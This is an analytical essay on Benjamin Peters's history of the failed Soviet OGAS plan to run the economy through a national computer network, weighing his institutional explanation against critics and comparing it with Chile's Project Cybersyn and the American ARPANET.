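# Benjamin Peters on governing economies and societies by computer

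## Benjamin Peters and the Soviet plan to manage an economy by computer

Benjamin Peters is an American media historian at the University of Tulsa, best known for *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), a history of Soviet attempts to manage a planned economy through a national computer network. The most ambitious was the All-State Automated System, or OGAS after its Russian initials, which the mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed in 1962 and promoted until he died in 1982. Glushkov wanted the state to collect figures from factories across the country, compute what each should produce, and correct the plan as results came in, but the Soviet Union never built the network.

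Peters studied Russian and Eurasian affairs at Stanford and took a doctorate in communications at Columbia in 2010, according to his curriculum vitae (Peters, 2025). He has also edited *Digital Keywords* (2016), co-edited *Your Computer Is on Fire* (2021), and more recently turned to artificial intelligence. His *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) won prizes from the Computer History Museum and in Slavic studies. Yee (2017) notes in a review that the book is a political and institutional history with almost nothing on networking technology. Peters (2016) recalls that the project began when he found a footnote citing a 1962 CIA report on a Soviet "unified information network", of which he had never heard. He spent the next eight years doing archival research and interviews in Moscow and Kiev. He found little in the Moscow archives at first. Then the historian Slava Gerovitch sent him a draft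 article on the same question, which became the basis of the book, and introduced him to people in Kiev, where Glushkov had worked. Some of the papers Peters used were in the closet of an abandoned office.

### Cybernetics, condemned and adopted

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies, and its central idea is feedback. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees measures the room's temperature, switches the heating on if the reading is 18, and switches it off when the room reaches 20. This works without a theory of why the room was cold, as long as the reading is accurate and the heater responds. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose *Cybernetics* appeared in 1948, applied this scheme to animals as well as machines, and he and his colleagues soon extended it to human society. In cybernetic governance, officials use the same loop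 to manage an institution or a country. They measure its state, compare that with a goal and correct the difference.

Soviet writers denounced Wiener's book. In 1950 a contributor to *Literaturnaya gazeta* called him one of the "charlatans and obscurantists" whom capitalists pass off as scientists, and libraries withdrew the book from general circulation. A 1954 philosophical dictionary defined cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience" that aimed to turn the worker into an extension of the machine. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, interprets the campaign as far more anti-American than anti-cybernetic. Soviet ideologues were attacking genetics, relativity and structural linguistics in the same years, and there is no direct evidence that Stalin took part in the attack on Wiener. If Peters is right, the later reversal is less surprising, because the critics had never cared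 much about the content of their objections.

The reversal started in 1952, when Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer, found a copy of *Cybernetics* in the secret library of a defence design bureau and concluded that the official verdict was wrong. He won over his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, and they recruited Sergei Sobolev, who had worked on the Soviet atomic bomb and whose reputation protected them. The editors of *Voprosy filosofii*, a philosophy journal that was still printing attacks on cybernetics, agreed to publish an article by the three men if the Party approved. Party officials told the men to give public lectures first. Stalin died in March 1953, and the article came out in 1955.

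Wiener's model machine was the servomechanism, a device that corrects its own motion. The paper replaced it with the computer, which it presented as a general regulator for any control system. This change mattered a good deal for what followed, because an economy could count as a control system.

Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, called in 1956 for the automation of whole factory departments, and in 1961 the Party wrote cybernetics into its programme as one of the sciences that would build communism. Mathematical economists, until then marginal, regrouped under the name "economic cybernetics". They described the Soviet economy as a mass of interconnected control loops and planning as one enormous feedback system, according to Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009). Peters thinks cybernetics appealed to scientists tired of political interference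 because its mathematical language was neutral, and to officials because they hoped it would let them keep control of information without Stalin's violence.

### Why planners wanted computers

In a command economy, state plans, rather than market prices, determine what factories produce and who receives it. The Soviet leadership chose priorities, Gosplan (the state planning committee) turned these into national targets, and ministries and regional authorities divided the targets among factories and farms. The factories and farms then reported their results back up the hierarchy.

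Planning is difficult because most products are also used to make other products. Suppose the leadership wants ten thousand more tractors. The tractor works then need more steel, the steelworks need more coal and ore, the mines need more machinery, and making that machinery takes more steel. Planners have to repeat the calculation until the figures are consistent. In a market, a shortage of steel pushes up its price, and buyers and sellers adjust without anyone calculating what the whole economy needs. Soviet planners had no such signal and had to do the calculation themselves. *The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017) recounts how their errors led to shortfalls and gluts that spread up and down the chain of command and carried over into the next year.

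According to Reynolds, three million officials were tracking these flows by 1960. P2P Foundation's *OGAS* repeats Glushkov's 1962 estimate that, with paper methods, the planning bureaucracy would have to grow almost fortyfold by 1980. Forty times three million is 120 million people, which is presumably why another version of the forecast has the entire working population needing to become planners.

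In the 1970s Glushkov made the same point another way. He said that managing the Soviet economy had required about 10¹⁴ mathematical operations a year in the 1930s and now required about 10¹⁶. One person without a machine can do perhaps a million a year, so the job would take ten billion people. These are an advocate's round numbers, but they imply that nobody had ever properly computed a Soviet plan. At a million operations each, the three million officials of 1960 could have managed 3 × 10¹² a year, about three per cent of what Glushkov thought the economy had needed a generation earlier. Reynolds writes that managers and planners instead got things done through personal favours and informal ties that cut across the official hierarchy.

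A computer doing a million operations a second would need about 317 years to do 10¹⁶ of them, so a few hundred such machines could finish in a year. The arithmetic alone was feasible, but Glushkov needed a network to get the right figures to the machines on time.

Computers also offered the prospect of better plans through linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources when goals and limits are linear, meaning that doubling an activity doubles both what it yields and what it uses. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out an early version in 1939. For example, a workshop might make *x* beds, worth 3 units each, and *y* tables, worth 2 units each. Each piece takes an hour of labour, and 100 hours are available. A bed takes two kilograms of steel and a table takes one, and 150 kilograms are available. The planner must maximize 3*x* + 2*y*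 while keeping *x* + *y* ≤ 100 and 2*x* + *y* ≤ 150. The best plan is to make 50 of each, worth 250 units, compared with 225 for beds alone and 200 for tables alone.

A national plan can take the same form with far more unknowns. However, the method does not check its inputs. If the manager hides 30 kilograms of steel, the calculation gives 20 beds and 80 tables, worth 220, with no sign that any value has been lost.

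### The design of OGAS

Glushkov directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev and had already helped to create the Dnepr, a computer for controlling industrial processes that went into production in 1961. In January 1982, in the last weeks of his life, he dictated his memories of OGAS to his daughter. Malinovsky (2010) reproduces them in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*. The account is about as direct a source as there is on the design of OGAS, but it calls for caution on people's motives, because Glushkov was bitter about his opponents and Boris Malinovsky was his colleague and admirer.

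In November 1962 Aleksei Kosygin, then first deputy prime minister, told Glushkov to start work and put him in charge of a commission with the right to question any minister. Glushkov spent a week studying the Central Statistical Department and in 1963 visited at least a hundred sites, from mines to collective farms. He found statistical and planning offices still using mechanical calculators from 1939. The economist Vasily Nemchinov had already proposed large computing centres in the main cities, where staff from economic institutions would bring their problems and take home the results. Glushkov thought this obsolete. His institute was already processing data sent to Kiev from a research ship in the Atlantic, and he wanted the centres connected to one another and open to remote users.

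In Glushkov's plan, about 20,000 local computing centres, in large enterprises and ministries or shared among small enterprises, would collect economic data where it arose and send it to regional centres in the big industrial cities. The regional centres would exchange data over wide-band lines that could copy a magnetic tape in Vladivostok directly onto one in Moscow without loss of speed. A hub in Moscow would serve the national planners. Glushkov also developed a set of mathematical models of the economy that would use this regular flow of data.

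The accounts agree on the 20,000 local centres but differ on the number in the middle tier. Glushkov gave nearly 100 for the first draft and a little later spoke of "one to two hundred". Peters, in a passage reprinted by the P2P Foundation, writes of several hundred. Nearly 100 is the safest figure for the plan Glushkov submitted in 1964, since he gave it specifically for that draft.

The system was designed to carry traffic across the network as well as up and down it. An authorised user could consult its data bank from any point in the network after an automatic identity check, which was a remarkable proposal for the early 1960s. A manager in Kharkov with the right clearance, for example, could have called up a record in Novosibirsk without asking an office in Moscow to fetch it.

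The plan was also enormous. Peters describes a network that would grow step by step on existing and new telephone lines and go fully online after thirty years. Reynolds puts the staff at 300,000. Glushkov's preliminary budget was 20 billion rubles, with the main part of the work spread over three five-year periods, and he promised a return of at least 100 billion. He told Kosygin that the programme would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined, because it cut across industry, trade, planning and administration. According to Baltic Worlds, Soviet Lithuania still had only nine computers in 1968.

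Glushkov wanted to go further and replace cash with electronic accounts. In a 2019 interview with Krzysztof Gutfrański, Peters describes the idea as a real-time ledger of transactions. Institutions would pay each other by changing a record spread across the national network, without using notes or coins. Glushkov connected this with Marx's prediction of a communist society without money. Because the ledger would record every payment, planners could also see who had dealt with whom, and Glushkov hoped automated administration would make graft harder. Peters compares the scheme with cryptocurrencies because both are meant to replace trust between people with complete automatic records, though he grants that it had none of the technical features, such as the blockchain, that enthusiasts consider essential.

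The official proposal did not include electronic money. Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, approved the rest of the plan but warned that this part would only stir up controversy. Glushkov agreed to drop it, since the economic model would work without it, and proposed it to the Party's Central Committee in a separate letter. The committee discussed the idea several times without reaching a decision.

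### A pyramid, not a single centre

In an interview with the anthropologist Ilana Gershon, Peters said that all the Soviet network projects from 1959 to 1989 resembled "decentralized pyramids", except for a short-lived radial design, in which every line runs to the hub. In a pyramid, regional centres handle the business of their own areas, and OGAS added direct access between any two authorised points. Peters notes that the official economic plan had the same shape. Glushkov was laying his network over the existing administration, level by level. Peters therefore rejects the picture of OGAS as one giant computer in Moscow giving orders to everyone else. Some reviewers describe a more centralised system. Graham (2016), reviewing *How Not to Network a Nation*, wrote of computers "linked together and controlled centrally", and the reviewer for Times Higher Education called the planned infrastructure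 "rigidly directed".

"Decentralised" here describes the layout of the network and does not mean that factories would have chosen their own goals. Moscow kept command, and somebody would have had to decide who counted as authorised. Peters compares the network to a nervous system for the economy, with the state as the brain. Some Soviet liberals disliked OGAS because they saw too much central control in it. Graham's phrase is therefore wrong about the network's layout, but at least half right about who held authority.

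Kitov had proposed a nationwide network for civilian use in 1959, three years before Glushkov began, and others kept trying until 1989. No one managed to build it, even though the Soviet Union had some of the world's best mathematicians, had built nuclear power stations and had put the first person into orbit, and its rulers had officially declared cybernetics a science of communism. The American ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, went online in 1969. Peters writes in the book's introduction, part of which appeared on e-flux Conversations, that the Soviet failure was "neither natural nor inevitable".

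## Why the Soviet network failed, and whether institutions explain it

### Kitov's two letters

Anatoly Kitov, the engineer who had found Wiener's book in a secret library, wrote to Khrushchev in 1959 proposing that the state use computers to automate its administration and economic management. Khrushchev never saw the letter, but it reached Leonid Brezhnev, who later succeeded him, and Yee counts it as a success. Kitov then sent a second letter with a riskier proposal that civilian planners share the armed forces' computers. Mamali (2017), reviewing Peters's book for the *International Journal of Communication*, writes that no Soviet leader received this one. Kitov was put through a show trial, expelled from the Party and removed from his post for bypassing his military superiors. According to TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was*, he also had to leave the army.

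Commanders feared having to share information with civilians. They could have raised the same objection to any design, however well engineered.

Two other early proposals failed. Aleksandr Kharkevich proposed a unified communications system in 1962, but the effort ended with his death in 1965. A plan by N. I. Kovalev was short-lived and left few documents.

### The Politburo meeting of 1 October 1970

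Glushkov was a better politician than Kitov. His allies included Nemchinov and Nikolai Fedorenko, whose Central Economic-Mathematical Institute in Moscow worked on similar problems. But in 1965 the Soviet leadership chose a liberalising reform by the economist Yevsei Liberman over Glushkov's plan. According to Radynski (2017), in *The Great Accelerator*, the selling point of Liberman's reform was that it would cost no more than the paper needed to print it. Glushkov got another chance at the end of the 1960s, when the leadership learned of ARPANET.

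On 1 October 1970 Glushkov went to Stalin's former office in the Kremlin to ask the Politburo for approval. Brezhnev, now general secretary, and Kosygin, now premier, had promised their backing, but Reynolds recounts that both of their chairs were empty. Officially they were at state functions elsewhere. Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, used their absence to force through a counterproposal under which the state would install computers at important production sites but would not connect them. Glushkov also heard a speech about a poultry farm where a machine switched the lights on and off and played music when a hen laid an egg, and where egg production had gone up. He warned the Politburo that by the second half of the 1970s the economy would be in such trouble that they would have to return to the question anyway.

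Peters concludes, in a line Yee quotes, that OGAS was "neither fully rejected nor approved". The 1971 Party congress endorsed more local management systems but not a national network.

Garbuzov may well have seen a threat to his own ministry, since OGAS came under the Central Statistical Administration. But any finance minister would have hesitated to spend 20 billion rubles.

### Computers without a network

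According to the historian Slava Gerovitch's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), the ministries did get computers, but each built its own information system, disconnected from the others and incompatible with them. About 4 billion documents a year circulated through the Soviet economy in the early 1970s. By the mid-1980s, after computerisation, the figure was about 800 billion, or 3,000 for every citizen. A factory manager had to collect more than 60 signatures to produce an ordinary flat iron.

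Some local systems were useful. Gilbey, who reviewed the book for Times Higher Education, notes that individual centres and industries gained from linear programming, and Fedorenko's institute gave up on networks to concentrate on modelling single enterprises. Glushkov designed the control system for the Druzhba pipeline, which carried Siberian oil to Eastern Europe. Radynski calls it one of the largest networks ever created and thinks it was the closest Glushkov came to carrying out his ideas. In Donetsk, a pilot system supposedly handled everything from steel production to trolleybuses, but the only known description is in an obscure documentary about Glushkov.

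Managers had reasons to prefer standalone computers. In a declassified report on Soviet management systems, the CIA observed that industry had built few local networks and attributed this partly to technical deficiencies. It also expected managers to resist integrated systems more than separate ones, because integration leaves "little room for error or obfuscation".

### Peters's argument

Peters proposes that institutional conditions were the "primary reason" for the failure. He makes the case across the book and several interviews, and it comes down to four steps:

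1. The Soviet Union had scientists who could design a national network, and its armed forces already had working ones.
2. The design of OGAS suited the formal structure of the state.
3. Ministries gained by keeping their data and authority, and their officials were free to obstruct a reform that threatened either.
4. Conflict among institutions was therefore the primary cause of the failure.

Peters argues largely by elimination. In the Gershon interview he rules out censorship, backward technology and inefficient hierarchy, which leaves the infighting. An argument of this kind is weaker if it leaves out plausible explanations, and this one leaves out the project's cost and size. Yee thinks OGAS failed because it was a mega-project tied to the reconstruction of the entire Soviet economy, and that Soviet institutional culture mattered less.

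Peters has a fair reply to at least half of this. A project that reorganises the whole economy needs every ministry's consent, so the size of OGAS hurt it partly through the officials whom Peters blames. The objection about cost is harder for him to answer. Liberman's reform was nearly free, unlike OGAS, and even a perfectly cooperative government might have chosen it for that reason.

The claim about the ministries has the best support. Maceviciute (2017), who worked on information systems at Vilnius University in the last years of the Soviet Union, recognises Peters's picture of competition between ministries and tension between levels of management. She says that everyone experienced the gap between the ideal command economy and how it really ran. Her experience was in libraries, far from the top leadership. Still, the ministries' computer systems were incompatible, as one would expect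 if officials wanted computers but did not want to share the information in them.

Self-interest does not explain all of the opposition, though. The liberal economists who disliked OGAS objected to central control on principle, and Mamali points out that Glushkov wanted the state to keep dossiers on every worker, which people with no ministry to protect could also oppose.

### Heterarchy, hierarchy and market

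Peters uses the word "heterarchy" to describe the Soviet state, which had a strict chain of command but could not get its own ministries to cooperate. He takes the term from the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the sociologist David Stark. In a heterarchy, each actor answers to several competing standards of value, and no agreed ranking settles which comes first.

In a pure hierarchy, two officials who disagree can appeal to someone who outranks both. In a market, people may disagree about what a thing is worth, but the price gives them a common measure. A Soviet factory director had neither to settle the conflicting demands on him. The ministry might judge him by tonnes produced, the finance officials by what he spent, and the local Party committee by whether he had helped a neighbouring plant. He often relied on *tolkachi*, or "pushers", fixers who obtained supplies outside the plan.

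An invented case shows why this is worse for a planner than ordinary disagreement. Three authorities compare plans A, B and C for a factory. The ministry ranks them A, B, C. The finance officials rank them B, C, A, and the Party committee ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever plan the factory adopts, a majority would prefer a different one. Linear programming cannot help because it requires a single quantity to maximise, and the authorities have not agreed on one.

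Peters uses the concept of heterarchy to dispute the sociologist Manuel Castells's claim that the Soviet Union could not absorb network technology because it was a "statist hierarchy". In *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, Peters told Stephen Hutchings that the state was a hierarchy only in principle, and that its informal heterarchy in practice made it incompatible with networks. Castells's explanation implies that the state had to loosen its control before a network could work, while Peters's implies that a government able to command its ministries might have built OGAS.

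The 1970 meeting fits both views, which is awkward for Peters. Garbuzov's success looks like heterarchy, since a minister defeated a project that the two most powerful men in the country had said they would support. But he succeeded because those two men were absent. If their presence would have saved OGAS, then authority at the top still mattered a great deal, and the state was more hierarchical than Peters allows.

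Yee found heterarchy "too vague to be at all useful", and the criticism has some merit. The term means that many standards competed, but it doesn't predict which one would win in a given dispute or how much conflict a project can survive. Economic historians have described similar facts in plainer terms. In *Hierarchies and Markets*, a study of the defence industry under Stalin, Harrison and Markevich find a command hierarchy that contained market-like structures, with overlapping agencies for planning, arbitration, audit and state security, each of which a reader can check against the archives.

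Peters can answer that he uses "heterarchy" for a definite purpose, to deny that the Soviet Union had a single chain of command that a few people disobeyed. That is a substantial claim, and he states it clearly enough when he calls the Soviet economy "hierarchical on paper and heterarchical in practice". But his explanation of why OGAS failed hardly depends on the term, because it requires only that the ministries had something to lose and the means to obstruct the project.

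### How bargaining spoils a perfect plan

Vertical bargaining, in which lower and higher levels of an administration negotiate over targets and resources, is one of the disorders that Peters groups under heterarchy. Another invented example, not Peters's own, shows how it distorts a computed plan. Ten factories can each make 100 units a year. Their managers earn a bonus for meeting the target, and the target depends on the capacity they report, so each reports 85. A perfect optimiser using these reports plans for 850 units, although the factories could have made 1,000, and a faster computer would only produce the same plan sooner.

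The planner may suspect the trick and raise every target by 15 per cent, which brings the total to about 978 and recovers most of the loss. But a manager who had honestly reported 100 would now have a target of 115, which the factory cannot meet, and would lose the bonus. Next year that manager will also report 85, and the others may report 75.

Soviet firms also misreported their supplies. Tony Cliff, a Marxist critic of the Soviet system, quotes a description of firms that requested more materials than they needed and understated their stocks. The procurement offices knew too little to judge each request, so they cut orders indiscriminately or by a set percentage, and the firms exaggerated more the next time. Cliff adds that production plans changed often but supply plans did not. The production plan at one plant in Baku changed 15 times in 1954. This mismatch gave managers good reason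 to keep hidden reserves, so dishonesty only partly explains the practice.

Glushkov warned in interviews that deliberate lies fed into the machine would multiply and "destroy the whole thing". A national network might have exposed some of them. If a steelworks records a delivery large enough for 100 units and the factory that received it reports a capacity of 85, anyone who can see both records will notice the discrepancy. This connects with Peters's claim about obstruction, because a manager who relies on hidden reserves has more to fear from a network if it works.

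### Whether the technology was good enough

Peters rejects technological backwardness as an explanation for the network's failure. In *The Soviet Internet*, a conference abstract, Peters (2016) gives the idea one sentence, calling it "disproven by functioning military networks". He told Gizmodo that the Soviet Union had "all of the technical brilliance" it needed. Yee complains that Peters's book does not discuss Soviet computing and telecommunications generally, or say whether the planners got as far as details such as addressing and routing. Gilbey also hoped for more technical information.

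The omission matters because the Soviet Union had too few computers for OGAS. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) cites a census of January 1970 that counted 5,500 working computers in the Soviet Union and 62,500 in the United States. OGAS called for 20,000 local centres, and every computer in the country would have equipped little more than a quarter of them. Soviet industry built only about 350 of its best machine, the BESM-6, over twenty years. Reynolds also doubts that early mainframes could have processed so much data.

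Military networks also leave the question open. They show that Soviet engineers could connect computers, but not that the country could build a network of 20,000 sites. Military projects served far fewer sites and could call on the best machines and generous funding.

Peters has two replies to the argument that a shortage of computers stopped the network. Glushkov never asked for everything at once, and a programme lasting fifteen to thirty years could have waited for more machines. His better reply is that the Politburo agreed to install computers but refused to connect them. If the shortage had been the main obstacle, one would expect the Politburo to have limited the number of computers. Its decision is good evidence that the opponents objected to connecting them, although long-distance lines were also expensive, and Garbuzov may have been concerned about the cost.

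A deeper problem is that the technical and institutional explanations overlap. By the early 1970s, competing ministries had left the Soviet computer industry in disarray, without common standards for the equipment attached to its machines. Part of the technical lag was therefore an institutional failure. This supports Peters's account of the cause but undermines his claim that the technology was adequate. His argument would be better if he admitted that the Soviet Union was behind and explained why.

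### Gerovitch, Graham and the path not taken

Gerovitch (2008), in *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network*, follows the proposals through the Party and government offices that debated and revised them. He looks at cyberneticians, mathematical economists, computer specialists, bureaucrats and liberal economists, and stresses that seemingly technical proposals had a political side. Gerovitch and Peters agree on most of what happened, but their accounts are not independent, since Peters built on the article.

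Peters and Gerovitch differ on hierarchy. Peters told Gizmodo that even the hierarchical state "wasn't a problem". In his 2015 essay, Gerovitch calls the ministries "separate fiefdoms", much as Peters would, but he also blames the centralised hierarchy for forcing all information through narrow channels. He concludes that feedback works well when self-motivated free agents use it but brings stagnation when a single controlling agency does, which puts him much closer to Castells than Peters is.

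The two accounts are easier to combine than Peters's wording suggests. Each ministry could be a strict hierarchy internally while the ministries fought one another like rival firms. The hierarchy would then keep a factory from dealing directly with a supplier in another ministry, and the rivalry would keep the officials above it from cooperating on its behalf. Peters is right that hierarchy alone does not explain the failure, but he goes too far in ruling it out as a cause.

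In an article quoted in *A lost cyber utopia* (2020), Gerovitch also explains why reform from within was so difficult. The cyberneticians hoped to reform the government with a "technological tool whose uses the government itself defined". Peters similarly writes that the reformers had to win the support of the system they meant to reform.

Graham, a historian of science at MIT, accepts the institutional explanation but draws a gloomier conclusion from it. Peters treats OGAS as a path the country might have taken, whereas Graham thinks rivalry was inherent in the Soviet system. He argues that people fight over money in capitalist societies and over prestige and influence in socialist ones, often through their institutions. Capitalist economies can function without much cooperation among institutions, but a planned economy depends on it, so infighting was fatal there.

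When Hutchings asked about structure and accident, Peters said that institutional unrest was why the network failed and also why it might have succeeded, because almost any reform was conceivable in such disorder. But a reform could be conceivable and still be unlikely to succeed. Even if Brezhnev and Kosygin had attended on 1 October and the Politburo had approved everything, Glushkov would have needed fifteen years or more of cooperation from the ministries that had resisted him since the early 1960s, when Kosygin's support had not been enough to get the network built. The absence of Brezhnev and Kosygin makes it plausible that Glushkov could have won the vote, but it does little to show that he could have built the network, and on that question Graham has the stronger case.

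### From one failure to a general rule

Peters draws a lesson that applies well beyond the Soviet Union. "No design values will save us from institutional practices," he told Olga Dovbysh in an interview after a 2019 conference speech. He meant that designing a network with democratic or peer-to-peer intentions cannot prevent private control in the long run. He added that innovation in networks requires collaborative, functioning institutions and often a well-managed state subsidy.

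A single failure can show that a good design is not enough. OGAS had a gifted designer, a layout that matched the official plan and, for a time, powerful supporters, but the Soviet Union never built it. The doubts about Soviet technology weaken this example, but it still holds because Kitov ran into trouble over who would control the computers before anyone had tested his design.

The stronger reading, that institutions generally outweigh design, needs more evidence than this. The Soviet Union tried several designs over thirty years, but all the civilian ones faced much the same institutions. The repeated failures therefore suggest that changing the design did not help, but they cannot show what would have happened under different institutions. Also, nobody ever operated OGAS, so its history is evidence about which networks get built, while Peters's remark to Dovbysh is mainly about what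 happens to networks once they exist.

The control system for the Druzhba pipeline is the most instructive Soviet comparison, because it had the same designer and state as the failed network but went into operation. The pipeline had a single purpose, the leadership badly wanted it, and no finance minister had to fear for his ministry. These institutional advantages came partly from the design. A control system for one pipeline needs far fewer people's consent than one for an economy, and the designer decides which to propose. Peters is more careful in an Aeon essay, excerpted in OODA Loop's *How the Soviets invented the internet and why it didn't work*, where he writes that supporting institutions "often make all the difference". The Soviet evidence supports that claim much better than it supports a rule without exceptions.

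## What the comparison with Chile and the American ARPANET shows

Peters compares OGAS with ARPANET and Chile's Project Cybersyn. The US Defense Department funded ARPANET from 1969. Salvador Allende's socialist government built Cybersyn from 1971 to 1973 to help manage nationalised industry. Unlike OGAS, ARPANET and parts of Cybersyn went into service.

| | OGAS | ARPANET | Project Cybersyn |
|---|---|---|---|
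| Purpose | Manage the whole Soviet economy | Let research groups share computers | Monitor and steer nationalised factories |
| Sponsor | Soviet state, which never fully committed | US Defense Department | Corfo, Chile's state development agency |
| Equipment | Plan for 20,000 local computing centres | Research computers at four sites in 1969, more later | Telex machines and one mainframe |
| Guiding image | Nervous system for a body of workers | Distributed brain of users | Nervous system, with "the people" at the top |
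| Outcome | Separate local computers | Working network, forerunner of the internet | Telex network in regular use, the rest unfinished |
| Cause of ending | Ministries resisted and the Politburo withheld approval | Newer networks replaced it by 1990 | Military coup of September 1973 |

### How Cybersyn worked

In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer with a senior post at Corfo, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to managing companies. Allende's government was taking over firms faster than it could manage them. Fewer than a quarter of the firms it expropriated in its first year were on its original list, partly because workers seized factories on their own initiative. Eden Medina, a historian of technology at MIT, used documents and interviews with the participants to reconstruct what happened next. Her account appears in *Diseñar la libertad,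 regular una nación* (2014), the Spanish version of a 2006 article, and in a later book.

Chile had few computers. The national computer company owned four mainframes and offered Beer time on one. But the state telecommunications company had 400 unused telex machines in storage, as Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn*, and these could send text and figures over existing lines. Beer proposed using them to connect factories to the mainframe.

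Engineers visited the factories, drew a flow chart of each one's production and picked about five figures to watch, such as energy or raw materials used. They also tracked the share of workers absent each day, as a measure of social unease. Each firm sent in its figures once a day, and a program called Cyberstride discarded those within the normal range. It then used Bayesian forecasting, which revises probabilities as new data arrive, to estimate whether an unusual figure was a passing anomaly, a lasting jump or the start of a trend.

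Suppose a textile mill normally makes between 950 and 1,050 metres of cloth a day, and it reports 1,000, then 930, then 870. The 930 might mean only that a loom broke. After the 870, the program would treat a real decline as more likely. In Beer's design, the alert went first to the mill's own manager, who had a fixed time to fix the problem. If the manager failed, the alert went to Corfo's committee for the textile industry, and after that to Corfo's top management. Beer called the choice of these time limits "designing freedom", because a longer limit gave a factory more time to solve its own problems.

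The daily routine was cruder. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office received the figures every afternoon, processed them and sent the results straight to Corfo without notifying the factory managers. This skipped the step meant to protect the factories' autonomy. The team also had to keep reminding managers to send their data. Even so, by May 1973 the system covered 26.7 per cent of the nationalised industries, more than a hundred in all.

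The best-known part of Cybersyn was its operations room, where officials were meant to discuss problems that the lower levels had not solved. Medina (2012), in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, describes a hexagonal room with fibreglass chairs whose armrests had buttons for changing the images on the wall. The displays looked electronic but were slides, some hand-drawn, projected from behind the wall. Beer left out keyboards because he assumed the men in the chairs could not type. He also hoped workers' committees would use the room one day. Allende tried one of the chairs on 30 December 1972, but the room never went into service. An economic simulator for testing policies remained experimental.

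### The October strike and the coup

In October 1972 about forty thousand truck owners went on strike, with substantial American funding, and blocked roads to stop food and fuel from moving. Flores set up a command centre in the presidential palace and others for areas such as transport, energy and health, and linked them by telex. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Officials used it to learn which roads were open and where supplies were short. An energy official at Corfo said they could coordinate the 200 trucks still loyal to the government. Both members of the Cybersyn team and outsiders who used the network told Medina that it helped the government survive until the strike ended on 2 November.

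This worked because messages travelled fast and people had the authority to act on them. The statistical alerts and the operations room played no part, so the strike is weak evidence that a computer can manage an economy. Afterwards Corfo came closer to what Beer had promised by using the telex reports to write a daily summary of national production. The figures were a few days old, whereas the government had previously waited six months for them.

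When the truck owners struck again in August 1973, officials could still see which roads were open, but they could not stop opponents from attacking the trucks that kept running. On 11 September the armed forces overthrew Allende, who died that day. They stopped work on Cybersyn, and one soldier stabbed the operations room's slides with a knife.

Peters has written little about Chile. He mentions Beer in passing in interviews and discusses Cybersyn in part of one chapter, published in 2021. Chile also cannot serve as a test of his theory of institutional failure, because the coup ended the project before anyone could find out whether Chilean agencies would have obstructed a larger system.

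The way Cybersyn began gives Peters's argument more support. Flores told Medina that he had not needed to convince anyone, because the project was small compared with Corfo's huge resources. Corfo also ran the nationalised factories, whereas Glushkov needed data from ministries that did not answer to him. Peters would expect a project with one sponsor to start more easily, though a sceptic would reply that cheap projects generally start more easily too.

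Some evidence also comes from the factory floor, and most of it favours Peters. Allende wanted a "decentralizing, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic" system, and Beer thought that workers should model their own factories. The engineers had instructions to consult workers' committees, but they often talked down to workers or dealt only with managers. Most workers never knew that Cybersyn existed. An engineer who modelled textile factories complained in 1973 that managers accepted Beer's work only as a way to make traditional management more efficient. All this happened before the coup, so the coup cannot explain it. But the team had planned training for workers and never had time to see the results.

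### A brain of users and a body of workers

Peters told Gershon that ARPANET's designers imagined the nation as "a single distributed brain of users". Glushkov, he said, imagined the state as the brain, the network as its nervous system and the workers as the body.

The American image goes back to Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, who designed a network without a centre. His method, now called packet switching, cuts a message into small pieces that can travel by different routes, and the receiving computer puts them back together. If one junction fails, the pieces take another route. Gilbey considers OGAS almost the opposite of such networks. That is a fair description of its levels of command, but a less fair one of access across the network.

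Peters says that Beer's picture was "not entirely unlike" Glushkov's, and he is right to qualify the comparison. Beer modelled his system on the human nervous system, with five levels, and reserved the top one for the president. But when he explained this to Allende in November 1971 and came to the fifth level, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, the people." Beer told this story, and his interpreter confirmed it to Medina. Whether the president or the people held the top level in theory, the daily figures went to Corfo.

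Warren McCulloch, from whom Peters took the word "heterarchy", influenced Baran's design and informally taught Beer. McCulloch's ideas about the brain thus influenced both Baran's network, which had no centre, and Beer's system, which had a strict order of levels, so they are unlikely to have determined either design.

Peters warns against taking any of these images literally. "No national network projects resemble the human mind in practice," he told Gershon, and he thinks the gap between the metaphors and the work of building networks matters more than the differences among the metaphors. He joked to Gutfrański that the liver would be a better organ for the internet, since it filters what people consume and secretes bile. In the same interview he dated the American brain image to the period after ARPANET became commercial. If he is right, the image fits what the network became better than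 what its designers intended.

### Cooperative capitalists and competitive socialists

On 29 October 1969 a researcher tried to send the word "login" over ARPANET, and the connection failed after two letters. Peters knows of no direct Soviet reaction to ARPANET, though he told Gutfrański that the Soviet leaders clearly knew about SAGE, an earlier American air-defence system, by the Politburo meeting of October 1970. The lack of a known reaction casts some doubt on accounts that say news of ARPANET revived OGAS, and on Gilbey's suggestion that ARPANET doomed it.

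Peters's central proposition, which e-flux quotes from his book, is that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists". The American government paid for ARPANET, and researchers at different institutions worked on it together, whereas Soviet institutions competed with each other. Peters concludes that the first global networks came from the capitalists' cooperation.

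State funding cannot be the whole difference, because OGAS would have been a state project too. The argument therefore depends mainly on cooperation, and the American record on cooperation is mixed. *Soviet or Internet*, Baruch Gottlieb's 2016 review of Peters's book, retells the book's account of Baran, who gave up after meeting indifference from the military establishment. Americans built a packet-switched network only after British researchers had arrived at the same idea. So American institutions could also stifle a good proposal. But the United States had a second sponsor that was willing to take up the idea later and did not need the consent of everyone who had ignored it the first time.

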